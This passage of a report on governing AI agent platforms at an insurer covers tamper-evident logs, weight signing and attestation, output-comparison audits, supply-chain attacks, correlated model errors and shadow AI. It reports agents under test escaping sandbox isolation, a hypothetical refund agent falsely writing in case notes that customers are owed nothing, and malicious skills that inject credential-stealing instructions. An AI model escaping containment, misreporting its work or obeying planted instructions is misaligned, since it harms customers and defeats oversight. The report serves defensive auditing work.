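Each hash depends on its entry and the previous hash. If an administrator changes the amount in entry 40 from $600 to $150, *h*₄₀ and all later hashes no longer match. An auditor can find the first mismatch by recalculating the chain.

But an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes too. The insurer has to send the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it, such as to the auditor, perhaps once an hour. Someone could then rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection. Storage that prevents files from being overwritten would further limit which entries they could change.

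A hash chain can't reveal that the gateway left out an entry or wrote a false one. To find these problems, the auditor needs records from other systems. Every refund in the payments database should match an entry in the session log. If the database has 812 refunds for November and the log has 809, someone may have bypassed the gateway. The auditor can also compare the log with the model supplier's bill, which may show usage missing from the log.

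### Weights on the insurer's own machines

The session record names the model the harness requested, but it doesn't prove that this model answered. What proof is available depends on who runs the machine.

If the insurer runs the model itself, it can hash the weight files and compare the result with the approval record. A digital signature also identifies who published the files. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025. It hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, so the signature check fails if any file changes. These files include settings that affect the output, such as the template that formats the conversation for the model.

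The insurer should check the files each time a server loads them, because someone could replace them after an earlier check. Even a correct file can run differently from the version the insurer tested. Some serving software saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits when it loads the file, which can change the model's answers. The record should therefore include the serving software and its settings. A valid signature does not show whether the publisher trained a good model.

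### Attestation for remote machines

If another company runs the machine, the insurer can't inspect the disk. Some processors can produce a signed report on the software they are running, a process known as remote attestation. For a model, it could work like this:

1. The insurer sends the machine a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The processor hashes the software that it loaded into a protected area.
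3. That software hashes the model's weights before loading them and adds the result to the report.
4. The processor signs the report, including the random number, with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
5. The insurer checks the signature and compares both hashes with the approved ones.
6. The insurer sends its requests over an encrypted connection tied to that report, so the supplier can't pass them to a different machine.

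The third step is easy to overlook. A report on the software alone might prove that the machine runs an approved serving program without showing which weights the program loaded.

This could work even if the supplier keeps the model's weights secret. The supplier would publish only a hash of the weights, and the insurer could confirm that today's model is the one it tested in June. But the supplier has to offer attestation, and an insurer that calls a commercial model by name normally receives an answer without an attestation report.

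The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server taps its memory and extracts keys used for attestation, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The company running the server has physical access, and the insurer wants to check that same company's honesty. Attestation therefore protects well against a mistaken configuration or a remote intruder, but less well against a dishonest operator.

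### Comparing the outputs of a hosted service

Without attestation, the insurer can only look at the answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected repeated answers to the same prompts from a hosted service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *x* and *x*′ be two answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ two answers from the service, and *k* a function that scores how similar two answers are. The squared discrepancy is

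MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

E means the average. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar to each other as answers from one source, and the result is zero. For a simple example, suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service 70%:

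MMD² = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08

Real answers are longer, so Gao and colleagues used a simple function that compares strings of text. They tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by compressing them, training them further or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it detected the alteration about three times in four.

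They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, where the usual 5% false-alarm rate would produce one or two by chance. Compression or different serving software could cause such a difference, so it doesn't prove that a supplier cheated or even that the answers were worse. The result is also more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about any supplier today. But it shows that customers couldn't rely on a model's name to know what they were getting.

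The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which the insurer can't get for a closed model such as Claude. The insurer can still detect a change by repeating a fixed set of questions, but this wouldn't reveal that the supplier had been running the wrong model from the start, because the answers would keep matching.

A supplier could also make substitution hard to detect, for example by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues compared several ways of auditing hosted models and found that tests based only on text were weak against subtle changes and against suppliers that adapt to the test. If the supplier in the yes-or-no example uses the substitute for one request in ten, the service answers "yes" 88% of the time and MMD² falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The insurer would then need roughly 100 times as many samples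 to detect the difference. A supplier that recognised the test prompts could send all of them to the correct model, so the insurer should mix them with ordinary claims.

Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, carry more information than the words themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token and tracked its average scores. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many commercial services don't return these scores, and a dishonest supplier could falsify them.

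For a hosted model, the insurer can expect to detect large or lasting changes, but it can't prove which model answered a particular customer on 18 November.

### A contained agent can still do bad work

Suppose the insurer overcharged 100 customers, all of whom complained. The refund agent pays 70 of them and wrongly writes in the case notes that the other 30 are owed nothing. Each session used the approved model and tools, opened one customer's records and refunded less than $200. The log is complete and nobody has altered it. This platform would pass its audit, as would one whose agents did nothing, because the audit checks only that the agents stayed within their limits and that the log is intact.

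The platform's Profile covers only containment, so evidence about an agent's work belongs in the agent's own Profile. That Profile can include minimum standards that a good average can't offset, such as no invented facts in a draft. But an asserted Profile involves no testing. If the insurer follows the cheap plan of verifying the platform and leaving most of its agents at the asserted level, it may have strong evidence that those agents can't do certain things but no test evidence that they do their jobs well. Neither kind of Profile covers fairness, explainability or compliance with consumer law.

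The session records make the missing evidence easier to collect. For refunds, the insurer can use ordinary software to compare what each customer overpaid with what the agent returned, which would find all 30 mistakes if the payments database is correct. People have to read the letters, but they can see the same file that the agent saw.

### What the rules require

American banks have long made this kind of comparison for credit and fraud models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, calls it outcomes analysis and describes it as part of model validation. The guidance also covers monitoring, model inventories, and independent experts with enough standing to force changes. Under the guidance, banks should validate the models they buy as well as those they build, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

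Much of this guidance would suit an agent platform, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under its general risk management. A bank's agent could therefore fall outside the guidance while a conventional fraud-scoring model it calls falls within it.

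SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Hsu and colleagues argue that excluding agents gave banks flexibility but left a gap in supervisory expectations. Their Profiles are partly meant to fill it. The agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

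In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that all three agencies were already questioning banks about agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The agencies wanted to know what limits banks put on agents, whether banks could track and audit the agents' decisions, and how they could shut the agents down.

The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on 4 November. The term is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The assurance section covers testing, documentation, vendor risk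 and internal audit.

Law firms' summaries of the OCC's AI supervisory framework include two points relevant to session records and configurations. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough when a supplier updates the model or someone changes a prompt. The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

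These banking documents don't bind the insurer, because US states regulate insurance. The association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which individual states can issue as their own. It says insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI systems and that regulators may ask for documents about those systems, including documents from outside suppliers. An insurer with good session records could answer such a request about a particular refund if its contracts also entitle it to the supplier's evidence about the model.

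## What a single standard platform costs, and how it fails

The insurer now has three approved models, five tool bundles and one gateway that checks every call. All its agents now depend on these same few parts, and on staff being willing to use them.

### Faults that reach every agent

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. A bad registry entry or an over-broad credential template can cause one on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues list this concentration of risk among the limitations of their scheme.

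Suppose the insurer has 50 teams, and any gateway has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If each team runs its own gateway and compromises are independent, the insurer should expect one compromised team a year, with a 64% chance of at least one. If all 50 teams share a gateway, the chance of an incident falls to 2%, but the expected number of compromised teams is still one, because an incident affects all 50. Specialists who run the shared gateway well might cut the risk to 0.5%, which would lower the expected number to 0.25 a year. An incident would still compromise all 50 teams at once, which is very unlikely with separate gateways.

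LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that connects applications to many suppliers' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions containing malware to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside address. The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems.

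Accounts of the attack's reach differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index and removed the packages, although Hnyk also used PyPI's download data. None of these figures is a count of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

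Teams working separately could also have installed the malware. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed an infected version. A team could therefore have installed LiteLLM through one of these packages without choosing it. An insurer with 50 separately built agents would have had to search all 50, while one with a shared gateway could have started with a single list of installed packages. But if the malware had been on that gateway, the attackers might have taken the credentials for every supplier, since the insurer keeps them there.

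Pinning, or fixing the versions of dependencies, protected many users. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official packaged gateway were unaffected because that package pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. It recommends lock files, which record the exact versions and hashes of an application's packages, and a "cooldown" that blocks releases less than, for example, three days old. Either would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM. A cooldown would also have blocked the bad versions of telnyx, a second package in the same campaign, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But a cooldown delays security fixes unless somebody makes exceptions for them. It also depends partly on other people installing a release first and reporting problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users.

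Tool registries have similar problems. GitGuardian, a security vendor, found a configuration bug at a popular hosting service for MCP servers. The bug exposed an administrator's credential that gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and could have let an attacker steal customers' keys. The service fixed it quickly, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A private registry at least keeps out much of what circulates in public ones. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign with more than 600 listings on public AI registries. Island, the company that uncovered it, advises businesses to build a catalogue of reviewed tools. But reviewing a tool once isn't enough. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills,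 waited for people to install the copies, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, a figure that does not count unique users. A private registry that accepted updates automatically would have passed the malicious instructions to every agent using the skill.

The insurer can limit the damage by giving each group of agents its own credentials and releasing registry updates to a few agents first. The shared registry also lets one administrator block a bad entry everywhere at once.

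### Shared mistakes

Approving one model for everything gives every agent the same weaknesses, which are a less visible common cause of failure. In a 2021 paper arguing against this kind of monoculture, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate program for ranking job applicants, yet make worse hires overall than if both had kept their own methods.

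An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms choose in random order from three applicants, only one of whom is good. The program ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%, and their mistakes are independent of the other firm's.

If both firms use the program, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 85% of the time. If both rely on recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, one rival remains, and the other firm's recruiters prefer her to that rival 72.5% of the time (the 60%, plus half of the 25%, because the rival they ranked above her may be the one already hired). The chance that somebody hires her is

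0.60 + 0.40 × 0.725 = 0.89

Yet each firm does better by using the program, whatever the other firm does. So both switch, and the good applicant is more likely to be left out.

Inside one insurer, a second review, such as one by an agent that handles appeals, is the equivalent of the second firm. Running the appeals agent on a different model from the claims agent helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

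Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

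Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of those excluded were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared error can't explain the whole gap.

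A more recent test adjusts for tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They looked at cases where at least one of two models was wrong, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this with the rate expected from the two models' error rates and the other models' answers:

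κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of zero means no more shared errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum. To find the pairs that shared the fewest errors, Tieman and Markou compressed the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share patterns. After correcting for which characters the answers contained, they found that κ averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing the least similar models might halve the excess shared errors but wouldn't remove them, and the researchers haven't tested whether systems built from such pairs are more reliable. Comparing the answers' meanings didn't help identify pairs with fewer shared errors, since κ was 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant.

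### What a second model adds

Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging two models' estimates. If each model's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + *r*) / 2

Adding a second model halves the error variance if the two models' errors are independent (*r* = 0). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that level, a second model cuts the variance by about 12% and the typical size of an error by 6%. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to the same paper, so adding a person may help more than adding another model. The models tested are now old, and the correlation may be different for current ones.

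Results in programming are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems and combined their programs by majority vote. Five-program votes raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving a checking agent new instructions is probably a poor substitute for giving it a new model. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, where a second opinion would be most useful.

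However, votes among programs from a single model were more reliable overall, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This may be because strong models supplied more of the programs in the single-model groups. An insurer that replaced a good model with a worse one for variety could easily lose more than it gained.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar errors. Both could be right, because the studies used different tasks and measures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having different suppliers is weak evidence that models are independent, and that buyers should measure independence again whenever a model changes.

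The insurer can do this with its own claims. Suppose two models each decide whether to pay or refuse 2,000 old claims, and each gets 100 wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 5 of the same claims (100 × 100 / 2,000), so the second model would disagree with about 95 of the first model's errors. If they are actually both wrong on 40, it disagrees with only 60. The second model may still be worth paying for, but the insurer shouldn't rely on it to disagree with 95.

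Shared errors matter less if the second model is only a backup in case a supplier withdraws the first. The insurer should prefer to catch mistakes with checks that don't involve a language model, wherever it can. Letting every team choose its own model wouldn't reliably produce variety, since teams might well choose the same popular ones.

### When staff go around the platform

A platform can't restrict an agent that runs outside it. Staff who tire of waiting for approval may use an unapproved one, so Dave Shanker, one of the managers Hurley interviewed, tries to give them at least a status update within 48 hours. An unapproved agent may have no gateway, no session record and no limit on the customer data that staff paste into it.

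It is hard to tell how common this is. Hurley cites a January 2026 report by Netskope, a cybersecurity company, which found that the average organisation used eight AI apps, up from six a year earlier. The number of generative AI apps that Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600. Netskope gains customers when businesses worry about such apps. Its figures, as Hurley reports them, also don't separate approved from unapproved apps, so they can't show that slow approval caused any of the growth. The case for faster approval rests mainly on managers' experience.

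The easiest remedy is a good substitute already on the platform, so the consultant Ferreira advises publishing the approved list. But if the approved model can't read a garage's handwritten invoices, pointing staff to it will only delay the workaround. Shanker asks what the team would lose without the new tool, and the answer should show whether the substitute is good enough.

A fast route helps when no substitute exists and little can go wrong. Ferreira would reserve it for tools that neither access sensitive data nor connect directly to company systems. It can also shorten the wait for other requests. Suppose the insurer can finish 20 full reviews a month and receives 25 requests. After six months, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about six weeks for review. If ten of the 25 qualify for a quick check, 15 remain for full review and the queue disappears. But a tool approved through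 the fast route may later gain access that would have disqualified it. A new feature from a familiar supplier can add such access, so Ferreira advises checking what data each new feature can reach.

Some requests are urgent but too risky for the fast route. After a flood, the claims team might need a translation model that nobody has fully tested. The insurer could grant a 30-day exception that lets the model draft letters for employees to check but gives it no payment tools. An exception for one tool bundle and one permission level adds one configuration, compared with ten if the model is approved for the whole platform. The control plane has to enforce the exception's end date.

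Exceptions become a problem when people keep renewing them. If 12 teams each hold one, the insurer has 42 configurations instead of 30, and the extra 12 are probably the least tested. A sensible rule would allow one renewal and then require the model to pass a full review or be removed. If teams often request the same exception, the approved list is probably missing something.

### When the isolation fails

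The tool list and the gateway depend on an agent being able to reach only what the platform connects it to. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached outside systems despite the isolation intended to contain them. The incident shows that configuring a sandbox does not guarantee that it will contain an agent. It does not show how often an office agent would do the same, because an evaluation is a different situation from refunding a premium.

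If isolation fails at the insurer, an agent's approved tools no longer determine what it can do. The session record may also be incomplete, so an auditor who sees only permitted calls in the log might conclude that nothing else happened.

The insurer therefore needs limits that still work outside the sandbox, such as the payment system's own maximum. SC Media's article also recommends monitoring what agents do. Some of that monitoring should run on separate machines, where a compromised sandbox can't switch it off.

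The insurer should test the isolation directly, for example by having a test session try to contact a harmless server it is not supposed to reach. It should repeat these tests after approving a more capable model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed, because an agent running on that model may find a weakness that earlier agents missed.

### One platform, several or none

| | One platform | Several platforms | Case-by-case approval |
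|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Many agents doing similar work | A few agents that could do far more harm than the rest | A few agents, or agents with little in common |
| Main cost | A single fault can affect every agent | The insurer maintains and audits several sets of controls | Every assessment starts from the beginning |
| Likely failure | Staff find it too restrictive and work around it | The platforms share a part that fails | Nobody keeps track of the agents after approval |

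The number of agents decides much of this. Let *F* be the work needed to build and audit a platform, *c* the work of assessing each agent on it, and *C* the work of assessing an agent on its own. The platform saves effort once the number of agents *n* satisfies

*n* > *F* / (*C* − *c*)

If the platform takes 90 weeks of staff time to build, and assessing an agent takes one week on the platform and four weeks off it, the platform must host 30 agents to save as much time as it took to build. Running costs and frequent retesting would change that figure, but an insurer planning eight agents probably shouldn't build its own platform. Its agents could still share a few components, such as the gateway.

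A second platform makes sense if losing one must not stop the other, or if a small group of agents needs much stricter rules. The two platforms have to be separate in the parts likely to fail. If the insurer's drafting and payments platforms had both fetched the latest LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March, both would have installed the malware. A shared login system or cloud administrator account would also expose both platforms to the same failure. Two models from different suppliers on one platform may protect the insurer better against a supplier's withdrawal than two platforms that use the same model.

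Case-by-case approval is better for work that doesn't fit a standard bundle. A fraud researcher who needs a different tool every week would spend much of their time asking for exceptions, and adding all those tools to the platform would make them available to everyone else. The insurer could give the researcher a separate machine with copied or invented data and no access to live systems. An agent that reads medical scans may also need a specialised model and tests that no other team can use.

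Individual approval also suits an insurer's first few agents. With only three running, the insurer doesn't yet know which tools people use together, so any bundles it defined now would be guesses.
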